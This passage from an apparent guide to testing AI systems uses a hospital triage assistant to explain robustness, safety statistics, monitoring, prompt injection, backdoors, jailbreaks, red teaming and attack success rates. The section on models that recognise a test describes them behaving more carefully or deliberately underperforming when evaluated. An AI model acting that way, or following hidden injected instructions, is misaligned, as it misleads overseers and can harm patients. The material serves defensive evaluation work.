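*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports how well current tools perform (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in many language models. Even on six much smaller image classifiers, trained to make proofs easier, the same tool failed to solve 5% of 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. Some tools also gave wrong answers. One had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner had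 one.

The competition also included a network of about 4,000 parameters that classifies medical queries. A separate model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier checks every point in a box that contains the numbers for the original sentence and a set of rewordings. The proof does not cover rewordings outside that box or the model that produces the numbers. The network's designers suggest using such small, verified networks to screen inputs to a larger system.

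Proving something about every possible message to a language model is far harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of 20 tokens. No verifier could check them one by one, so a proof would need a mathematical description of the allowed messages.

A proof also covers only the property specified. A local robustness proof shows that a network gives the same answer throughout the region, but it can't show that the network correctly identifies medically urgent messages, because medical urgency has no mathematical definition. The guarantee also may not hold for the running system. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behavior depended on how a computer rounds numbers and orders its calculations.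 Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks, because its guarantee applied only to exact arithmetic. The researchers designed the networks to cause this failure, so the result doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary networks.

### Where robustness tests break down

How a system performs on artificial disturbances may not predict how it performs on real ones. A program can blur a letter evenly, but a patient's photograph may have a shadow, a fold and a thumb over the dosage. The hospital can check by comparing the assistant's results on real poor scans with its results on clean copies of the same letters. If artificial blur lowers the assistant's sensitivity by 3 points and real poor scans lower it by 12, the blur test is too easy. Artificial rewordings may also be unrealistic. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that a model wrote their changes of tone, so real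 patients may write differently.

A high score may also mean only that the disturbances were mild. Rabanser and colleagues caution that the changes they tested cover only some of the shifts that agents meet in practice. In fault tests, *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs with the same fault and the same wrong result can still differ, because one agent may have seen correct information later and ignored it, while the other never saw it. Testers need the full record of each run to tell these cases apart.

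No test can cover every condition. Ten disturbances, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and testing 200 messages under all of them would take more than 200,000 runs. The hospital has to choose the likely and dangerous combinations, and some problems will appear only after release.

### Monitoring after release

Owotogbe and colleagues note that robustness evidence becomes outdated when the data, the model or the conditions of use change. Monitoring is used to detect such changes in the live system. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues distinguish data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the correct output for the same input changes. The hospital would have data drift if patients started sending voice transcripts, and concept drift if doctors decided that a certain rash now needed same-day treatment.

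Static monitoring compares recent inputs and outputs with earlier ones, often using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so it doesn't require correct answers. For message length, the test calculates the shares of old and new messages shorter than each length, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. The hospital could also track how often the assistant marks messages urgent. In the performance test it did so for 274 of 2,000 messages, or 13.7%. If the share fell to 10% of 4,000 messages in a later month, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The cause might be drift, or patients might have had fewer urgent problems that month.

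Dynamic monitoring compares the assistant's answers with correct ones, so nurses have to keep labelling a sample. The sample must include messages that the assistant marked routine, because those contain the missed urgent cases. In the performance test, 16 of 1,726 such messages were urgent. At that rate, nurses reviewing 500 would find only four or five urgent messages, or about nine if the share of missed cases doubled. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance, so the hospital might need several reviews to notice even a doubling.

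Updating the assistant also creates risks. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues describe shadow testing, in which a new version processes live messages alongside the old one without affecting patients, and canary testing, in which the new version first serves a small share of users, such as 5%. They also recommend a test before release to confirm that staff can restore the previous version. Otherwise, the hospital could detect a serious problem but be unable to stop it quickly.

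## Safety: how often the system causes harm, and how severe it is

Suppose a patient with stroke symptoms sends a message at 6:05 p.m., and the assistant correctly marks it urgent. The nurses stop checking the urgent queue at 6:00, so nobody reads the message until morning. All the software worked, but the delay could still leave the patient permanently disabled.

Engineers commonly define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering power grids, vehicles and similar uses. Hazards can come from gaps in a system's specification as well as from parts that fail. At the hospital, nobody had specified who reads urgent messages at night. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system in its setting, including the nurses and their working hours.

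*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels: the model, the agent (the model plus its tools and memory), and the deployed system (the agent plus the people and organisation around it). A test of the model alone would not find a problem such as a queue that nobody reads. An assistant that is safe in one hospital may be dangerous in another with fewer night staff.

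AI makes some of the usual safety methods harder to apply. Engineers normally trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues warn that this traceability is often inadequate for AI systems, whose requirements may start as vague goals. Some established safety standards prohibit AI in safety-related systems.

### From hazards to graded scenarios

Hazard analysis asks what could hurt someone and by what chain of events. One chain at the hospital might be:

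1. A patient having a stroke writes that his hand "has gone to sleep".
2. The assistant marks the message routine and books an appointment for Thursday.
3. No nurse checks the routine messages that day.
4. Treatment comes too late to prevent lasting disability.

Each link is something to test and a place to add a safeguard. Suppose 200 of the hospital's 200,000 messages a year describe a life-threatening emergency, and the assistant misses 8% of them, or 16. If nurses read every routine message within an hour and catch three-quarters of those misses, four patients a year go without prompt help. If the hospital drops the check to save time, the number rises to 16, even though the model hasn't changed. Even with the check, the true figure could be higher than four, because a message vague enough to mislead the assistant may also mislead a nurse.

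Testers turn each chain into scenarios that specify a patient, a message, a time of day and a calendar of free appointments. They run these in a copy of the hospital's systems so that the assistant's bookings don't affect real patients. Some scenarios should fall outside the conditions the assistant was built for. Al-Refai and colleagues cite ISO 21448, a vehicle safety standard under which developers define the conditions a system is built for and make it fall back safely outside them. For example, if a message arrives in a language the hospital has never tested, the assistant should pass it to a nurse.

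Testers then grade each failure by the harm it could do. The NHS, Britain's public health service, has a scale based on both the severity of the injury and the number of patients affected. The death of one patient is "major", while the deaths of several are "catastrophic". A severe injury with recovery expected in the short term is "considerable" for one patient and "major" for several. A fault that affects every stroke message should therefore get a higher grade than a one-off mistake that does the same harm to one patient.

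The hospital should report the number of failures at each grade instead of an average. It might require no failures graded major or above, and allow failures graded considerable in at most 1% of scenarios. If the assistant passes, it can move to a supervised trial, where it suggests a verdict on each real message and a nurse confirms the verdict before anyone acts on it. The trial may reveal hazards that the scenario writers didn't think of.

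### What a clean record proves

Even if the assistant gets through 300 scenarios without a severe failure, its true failure rate could be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

Let p be the chance of a severe failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

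(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the hospital, 300 clean scenarios show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With 200 emergencies a year, a 1% rate would mean two severe failures a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean scenarios. At five minutes per scenario, a nurse would need 2,500 hours to check them.

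One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a test with one failure needs about 475 scenarios to support the same 1% claim. If developers fix the fault, the repaired assistant is a new version and its count starts again from zero.

Rewordings do not count as independent trials here either. If the 300 scenarios were 30 situations, each written in ten ways, the limit might be nearer 10%.

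### The evidence from driverless cars

In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. The rule of three gives 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

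That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a tester needs to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

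| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

There is much less evidence on deaths alone. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison and publishes no separate rate. Even if those 271 million miles had included no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national human rate in 2013. The national figure also isn't fully comparable, because it covers freeways, motorcycles and heavy trucks, while Waymo's figures cover only surface streets.

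An outside study supports the broad result. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reports on an analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

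The comparison took a lot of judgment because human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies have to report even minor ones. The researchers therefore estimated which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and only 22% of the 736 crashes met that test. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

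All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a discussion in which the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same. Waymo's software changes constantly, and its totals combine many versions. The company defends combining them by arguing that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group to detect a difference. That is a fair statistical reason, but the 95% reduction still describes the fleet's history rather than any particular version of the software.

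Operating conditions can also change. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways, after three of its cars entered an active construction closure and another tried to get round police cars that were slowing traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Regulators called its freeway operation an "imminent hazard". The crash figures do not contradict that decision, because they leave out freeways.

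### Making limited evidence go further

Since nobody can run enough real trials to measure the rarest failures, testers add other kinds of evidence. Each kind reduces the number of trials needed, but relies on an assumption that the tester has to justify.

Simulation is the most direct way to get more trials. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. In the simulations, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results assume that the simulated cars and people behave like real ones. The test also uses only crashes that humans caused, so it cannot reveal mistakes that the software might make but human drivers rarely do. Similarly, if a hospital tests a system on 30,000 artificial patient messages that all describe a stroke the way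 a textbook does, it will not learn how the system handles patients who describe one differently.

Near misses happen more often than injuries, so testers can learn from them sooner. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided in the recent freeway incidents in California, so a count of crashes would not have revealed the problem. Similar incidents in May had already led to a temporary halt and corrective measures, but the near misses showed that these measures had not worked, as the regulator found that cars continued to enter construction zones.

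At the hospital, a near miss might occur when the assistant marks a heart attack as routine and a nurse catches the error in time. If records suggest one injury for every 50 near misses, 25 near misses a year imply one injury every two years. This estimate assumes that the ratio stays constant. If nurses come to trust the assistant and check its work less carefully, they will catch fewer errors. More patients will be harmed, but the estimated injury rate will fall because nurses will record fewer near misses.

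Arguments from a system's design can reduce the number of trials needed the most. If the assistant has no permission to cancel appointments, and the permission system works, nobody needs thousands of trials to show that it rarely cancels the wrong one. Two safeguards can also support a stronger claim together than either can alone. Suppose 300 trials without a miss show that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, and another 300 show the same for a separate keyword filter. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same emergency less than about once in 10,000 cases, which would otherwise take 30,000 trials to show. But both may miss a patient who describes a heart attack as "a bit of wind", so their failures are probably related and the combined rate is higher.

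Developers can set out such reasoning in an assurance case, or safety case. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims about what must be true, evidence from tests, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claims. They reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that the argument is the weak part for agents, because an agent can change after testing. It may build up memories from earlier conversations or choose new sources of information without anyone installing an update. They consider narrow claims easier to support, so "the assistant passes every message that mentions chest pain to a nurse" is a better claim to test than "the assistant is safe".

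### Whether a person can step in

Many safety arguments rely on someone noticing a mistake and correcting it. NIST says human intervention may be necessary where an AI system cannot detect or correct its own errors. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence does not prove there is oversight, since an agent may act too fast or too obscurely for anyone to follow. The hospital therefore needs to test the nurses and the assistant together.

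The first part is whether nurses notice the system's errors. Testers can put 60 wrong verdicts among the messages in a training copy of the system and count how many the nurses correct before an appointment would have been missed. If they correct 45, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 84%. The test should take place during an ordinary busy shift. Nurses who know that every tenth message contains a planted error will read more carefully than usual.

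A time limit makes the second part, stepping in, easier to test. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues describe a supervisor who can take over a drone within half a second of its distress signal, and an engineer who has 30 seconds to veto a critical action in a power grid. The right limit depends on how quickly harm follows. A few minutes might be enough for a wrong booking, but only if the system notifies the nurse about it.

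Testers should run a separate trial of shutting the assistant down. They should press the stop button while it is halfway through several bookings, count how many more actions it takes, and check what happens to the unfinished bookings. Incoming messages must also reach a person after the shutdown, because leaving messages from 300 patients unread would create a new hazard.

Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for information in unusual situations, so its crash figures reflect the performance of the cars and the staff together. If the company expanded its fleet without hiring more staff, the old figures might not apply to the larger fleet.

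### Three separate tests for language models

For a system built on a language model, "safety testing" can mean any of three things.

| Test | Who is asking | What counts as a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | An ordinary user with no bad intent | The answer could hurt someone who followed it |
| Harmful requests | Someone who wants help causing harm | The model helps |
| Dangerous capabilities | A tester trying to find out how much the model can do | The model can do something that would make serious harm easier |

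Harmful advice matters most to the hospital. Testers collect realistic questions, and doctors grade the system's answers by the harm they could cause, including through what they leave out. A reply that correctly explains the side effects of a painkiller is still dangerous if it doesn't tell a patient who has taken 30 tablets to seek emergency help. For an agent, testers also check for harmful actions, such as the wrong charges and refunds in the Princeton reliability study.

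A test with harmful requests measures how often the model refuses them. An example in the syllabus by Dussa-Zieger and colleagues requires a chatbot to score at least 95% for refusing to produce content that promotes violence, self-harm or hate speech. That pass mark would allow one harmful answer in 20, and it counts an insult and detailed instructions for violence as equal failures. Grading failures by severity would help here too, with none allowed at the top grades. Even then, 100 refusals out of 100 would only show that the model complies with fewer than about 3% of such requests.

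A model that refuses everything would score well on a test that only counts refusals, so testers need pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, an assistant should refuse to explain how to sedate a relative secretly, but it should answer a carer who asks whether a prescribed sedative is safe with alcohol. Security testing covers requests disguised to get past these refusals.

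Dangerous capability tests measure what a model could do without restraints, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. A model that refuses every harmful request may still be able to carry them out, so a perfect refusal score is no evidence that it lacks the capability. Testers may therefore use a version with its refusals removed. They may also give it good tools and plenty of time, because a low score is convincing only if they tried hard to bring out the capability.

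Few hospitals could run such tests, so they have to rely on the model's developer. Developers' methods are still unsettled. Richard and colleagues describe current practice as largely ad hoc and point to evaluation programme failures involving cyber capabilities, which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The hospital should ask which version the developer tested and which tools it had, because adding a tool can give the assistant abilities that the tested model lacked.

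### Models that recognise a test

Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The clue can be a message from "Test Patient 3", or a story in which every detail leads to one moral choice. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. In a capability test, the risk is that the model deliberately underperforms.

Testers can measure how well a model recognises tests by giving it a mixture of test conversations and real ones, asking which are which, and scoring the answers with the AUC used in performance testing. Asking directly may prompt a suspicion that the model would not otherwise have had. Testers can also count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this count can be too low because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

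Neither measure shows that recognising a test changes the system's behaviour. Testers can check this with paired scenarios, as they do for fairness and robustness. They write each scenario once with obvious signs of a test and once with the details of a real message, such as spelling mistakes and an irrelevant complaint about parking. If severe failures are more common in the realistic versions, the hospital should disregard the results from the artificial ones. The extra details could also cause a difference by making the message harder to understand, so the testers should check that nurses sort both versions equally well.

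Test results provide weaker evidence of safety if an assistant can tell that it is being tested. Suppose it passes 300 scenarios but recognises 200 of them as tests. If it might behave differently in those 200, only the other 100 provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate, calculated with the rule of three, rises from 1% to 3%. Running more scenarios of the same kind is inefficient, since two-thirds of them would be wasted, and it would not help at all if the assistant recognised every scenario. Even the 100 may be unrepresentative, because the most dangerous scenarios are often the least ordinary and so the easiest to recognise.

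The problem is hard to avoid because developers rely mainly on watching a model's behaviour, as Richard and colleagues explain. Some of the evidence has to come from actual use. Shadow testing would help, because live messages contain no signs of a test. But at 200 emergencies a year, collecting 300 would take 18 months, and the supplier would probably have updated the model by then.

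## Security: whether an attacker can make the system fail or leak

An attacker who finds one rare input that makes the hospital assistant fail can send it every day, so a good average score is weak evidence of security. Security testers therefore look for the system's weakest point as an attacker would, by choosing an input, watching the result and trying again.

### The threat model

Testing starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what access they have and what they want. Security specialists usually sort attackers' goals by the property that an attack damages: confidentiality (private information stays private), integrity (the system does what its owner intends) or availability (people can use the system when they need it).

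The hospital's threat model might include these attackers:

| Attacker | Access | Goal | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient who wants an earlier appointment | Can send messages | Get a routine message marked urgent | Integrity |
| A data thief | Can send messages and letters | Obtain other patients' records | Confidentiality |
| An extortionist | Can send messages in bulk | Stop the assistant until the hospital pays | Availability |
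| A dishonest employee of the supplier | Can change the training data | Make the assistant ignore certain messages | Integrity |

The threat model should also state how much the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who may only be able to send inputs and see outputs, with gray-box attackers in between. Most members of the public have only black-box access to the hospital's assistant. It still makes sense to show some testers the assistant's instructions and filters, because a former employee may know them, and an assistant that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one.

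A security test result applies only to attackers covered by the test's threat model, which specifies what an attacker can do. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for web-browsing agents against an attacker who can change a pop-up window and the look of pages the attacker controls, but not the user's task, the agent's instructions or the defence. A defence that passes this test could still fail against someone who can edit the agent's instructions.

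### The main kinds of attack

The NIST classification groups attacks by what the attacker wants to damage and what the attacker can control. The table lists the classes most relevant to the hospital.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the hospital could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input (evasion) | The message or letter | Correct verdicts |
| Poisoned training data | Some of the examples the model learns from | Correct verdicts, for everyone or only for chosen cases |
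| Hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection) | A document that the assistant reads | Control over bookings, or private data |
| Disguised requests (jailbreaks) | The user's own messages | The limits on what the assistant will help with |
| Extraction of private data | Questions to the finished system | Patients' privacy |
| Extraction of the model | Questions to the finished system | The supplier's trade secrets |
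| Exhaustion (energy-latency attack) | Inputs that take unusually long to process | Prompt service |

An altered input may look normal to a person. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that led driverless cars to swerve into oncoming lanes and image classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

Poisoning happens before the hospital receives the system, so it is harder to detect. One form, called a backdoor, makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. An assistant with a backdoor could still catch 92% of urgent messages in the performance test, because none of the 2,000 test messages would contain the pattern. The hospital therefore also needs evidence about the supply chain, such as where the training examples came from and who could change their labels.

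Hidden instructions can work because the assistant's language model receives both its developer's instructions and the patient's letter as text, and it may treat a sentence in the letter as an order. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A specially written email could make Copilot expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

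Qi and colleagues point out that the same attack does more damage through an agent than through a chatbot. A hidden instruction might make a chatbot write something misleading, but it could make an agent send out private files or run a program. If the hospital's assistant could only sort messages, the worst a malicious letter could do is make it sort one wrongly, but because it also books appointments, the letter might make it cancel someone's operation.

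### Private data

Patient data can leak from the assistant in two ways. The model may reproduce records it memorised during training, or the running assistant may reveal records it has access to.

Attackers who target the training data may try to recover whole records or infer one sensitive detail about a person. In a membership inference attack, they only try to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. Even this can be harmful, because if the supplier trained a model solely on patients from an HIV clinic, a person's presence in the data would reveal a diagnosis.

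The supplier can test for this with invented records. It adds some to the training data, holds back similar ones, and asks testers to work out from the model's behaviour which records the model was trained on. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

Average accuracy can hide a serious leak. Suppose half of 1,000 records were in the training data, and testers judge whether each one was. They are right about 520 of them, or 52%, which is barely better than guessing. However, they declared themselves certain about 20 of the records and were right about all 20. Guessing would produce that result about once in a million tries, so the model has probably exposed those records. The supplier should therefore report how many records testers could identify with confidence, as well as their overall accuracy.

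Testers check the running assistant by inventing patients in a copy of the hospital's systems and trying to obtain one patient's records through another patient's messages. Preventing this kind of leak may be simpler than testing for it. If the software gives the assistant only the records of the patient who is writing, the assistant has no one else's to reveal. Testers would then focus on whether anyone can get around that restriction.

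### Fixed suites, adaptive testing and red teaming

A fixed attack suite is a collection of known attacks that testers run unchanged against each version of a system. It takes little effort to run, and testers can repeat it after an update to check whether the update has reopened an old weakness. But developers can train a model to resist the attacks in a published suite, and real attackers will also try attacks that aren't in it.

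In adaptive testing, a person or program sees how the system responded and revises the attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) automated this with an AI agent that developed its attacks over hundreds of rounds. The agent made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations.

Defences that pass fixed test suites have often failed against testers who adapt their attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest attack's average success rate across defences on one small model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

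Red teaming is more open-ended than adaptive testing. An adaptive tester usually pursues a predefined goal, such as obtaining a record, while a red team may also look for goals that nobody considered. At the hospital, it might discover that an attacker could use the assistant's appointment reminders to send a fraudulent link to thousands of patients.

| Method | What a success for the attacker shows | What a clean result shows |
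|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | The system has a known weakness | It resists these particular attacks |
| Adaptive testing | An attacker with this access and effort can reach the goal | This tester failed within this budget |
| Red teaming | The system has a weakness, perhaps of a new kind | This team found nothing in the time it had |

Tests that find no weakness do not prove that the system is secure. Much of modern cryptography uses methods with mathematical proofs of security. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning methods, so developers adopt many defences simply because they appear to work. A better attack may later defeat these defences.

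When red teaming finds no leak, the hospital can make the result more informative by recording who did the testing, what they knew about the system and how long they tried. For example, it could report that two specialists who knew the assistant's instructions failed to obtain a record in ten working days. "The assistant passed red teaming" is less useful because it could also describe an afternoon of testing by a few volunteers.

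Before a red team starts, the hospital should specify which systems the team may attack, what it must do if it reaches real patient data, and whom it should call if something breaks. Afterwards, staff grade the findings by possible harm, fix the worst ones and attack the repaired version again. They can add each successful attack to the fixed suite of tests for future updates. ISO and IEC have given red teaming its own part in their series on AI testing, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7. "TS" stands for technical specification, which they use for subjects not ready for a full international standard.

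### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Reports need to specify which, because the two can be very different. Suppose testers make 50 attempts on each of 40 tasks, and 40 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 2%, but the rate per task is 2.5% if all the successes came from one task and 75% if they came from 30.

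A rate of 2% per attempt sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 and n = 100, this probability is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. It reaches 50% after about 35 attempts.

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts below 5%, the hospital would need to hold the success rate to about 0.05% per attempt. Showing that would take nearly 6,000 test attempts without a success, by the rule of three from safety testing. The result would also apply only to attackers who behave like the testers.

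Attempts are rarely independent, and the 87% can be far too high or too low.

| What happens over 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Each attempt has an independent 2% chance | 87% |
| The attacker repeats one attack on one task; it always works on 2% of tasks and never on the rest | 2% |
| The attacker learns, and the chance rises from 2% to 10% after 50 attempts | 99.8% |
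| The hospital blocks the attacker after 10 failures | 18% |

The 2% chance applies to an attacker who picks a task at random and keeps trying the same thing. A real attacker would move on to other tasks and might soon find a vulnerable one. Every later attempt on that task would succeed, and the attacker could share the method with others. Blocking the attacker after ten failures helps a lot, but only if the hospital notices the failures and the attacker can't open a new account.

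The testers should therefore publish the number of attempts alongside the success rate, and show how an attacker's chance of success grows with more attempts.

Some attacks are meant to cause errors that the system also makes without them. The assistant already marks 8% of urgent messages as routine. If that rises to 20% when an attached letter contains a hidden instruction, the attack accounts for only about 12 percentage points. Testers need to run the same messages without the attack to measure this difference.

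A system can also score well by being too restrictive to be useful, as with refusals in safety testing. Tests of agents therefore often measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack under way.

### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the results of a public test run by the security company Gray Swan AI. Participants tried to manipulate agents with instructions hidden in outside content such as emails, documents and code. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models.

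Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts, and every model failed at least once. The choice of model matters, since success rates ranged 17-fold, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even at 0.5%, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and the average participant made nearly 600.

Because the competition was large and used human attackers, it provides stronger evidence than a fixed test suite would. The exact rates are harder to interpret because they combine attempts by experts and beginners, including early experiments that had little chance of working. A skilled attacker would probably succeed more often. The rates also depend on the scenarios, none of which tested the hospital's own system.

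The organisers gave the full data to government security institutes in Britain and the United States, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. They published the test environment and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed ones. Withholding the rest keeps dangerous material away from attackers, but a hospital whose assistant uses one of those closed models would learn little by rerunning the published attacks.

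Developers have since released newer models, and Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Repetition helps keep the results current, but a change in the rates could come from better attackers as well as better models.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

These tests all focus on the model and the agent built around it. In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into the internal systems of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in under 12 hours. The agents did not need to defeat Claude because they got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT, as Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders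 test the company's systems and report flaws.

According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents accessed salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral warned that weaknesses in common business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations (Europa Press, *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic*, 2026). It says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

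Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral could not reach customers' conversations, Claude's replies, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of failing to disclose all its testing.

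*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the systems Cathedral reached contained some business contact details and basic account records. It also reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours do not cover the whole effort, and Anthropic's own software resisted attack better than the headline suggests.

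The two companies disagree about how severe the intrusion was and about Cathedral's conduct, but they agree on how the intruder got in. Even a perfect test of Claude would not have found that route. A tester who used the NIST classification as a complete checklist would also have missed it, because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity.

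Software that connects AI systems to other programs can have security flaws. In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, Matthews (2026) reports that researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in products built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced for such connections. Suppliers had released fixes for five flaws that the researchers had made public, but many of those disclosed privately still had no fix. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

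The hospital should therefore list everything connected to its assistant, including the scanner software, the appointment database and the supplier's support tools. For each item, testers can assume that an attacker already controls it and check what else the attacker could reach. If control of the scanner software gives access to every patient's record, the hospital has a serious problem, even if the assistant resists malicious letters well. Testers should also record how many of their actions the hospital's monitoring detects and how long the hospital takes to respond.

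The surrounding software can also provide protection that the model cannot. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested nine arrangements, and the only one that did not fail was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it. The filter let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

A filter works best when it can recognise what it must stop. The hospital could block any reply that contains another patient's record number. It could not write a similar rule for cases where a hidden instruction makes the system treat an urgent message as routine, because the filter would first have to recognise that the message was urgent.

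## Explainability: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The hospital assistant writes a short reason next to each verdict, such as "urgent: the patient reports chest pain". That reason may be medically sensible but unfaithful, meaning that it had no influence on the verdict. Nurses can't tell whether a reason is faithful by reading it, because an unfaithful one can sound just as plausible.

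### Who needs an explanation

A developer wants to find the cause of a fault. If the assistant keeps marking migraines as routine and mentions "mild pain" in its reasons, the developer can test whether those words caused the error by removing them and checking whether the verdict is corrected.

A nurse wants to know whether to rely on the assistant's verdict. To test whether the stated reasons help her decide, the hospital should compare nurses who see them with nurses who don't, and count how many of the assistant's mistakes each group corrects. Even a perfectly faithful explanation could fail this test if it is too long to read on a busy shift. NIST recommends fitting explanations to the reader's role, knowledge and skill.

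A patient whose message waited until Thursday may want to contest the decision. Kowald, Scher and colleagues say in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) that users should be able to question an AI system and influence its decisions. This patient needs to know what would have changed the decision on that message, so an explanation method that is right on average may not help. Testers have to change the stated factor in the patient's own message and run the system on it again.

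### Where explanations come from

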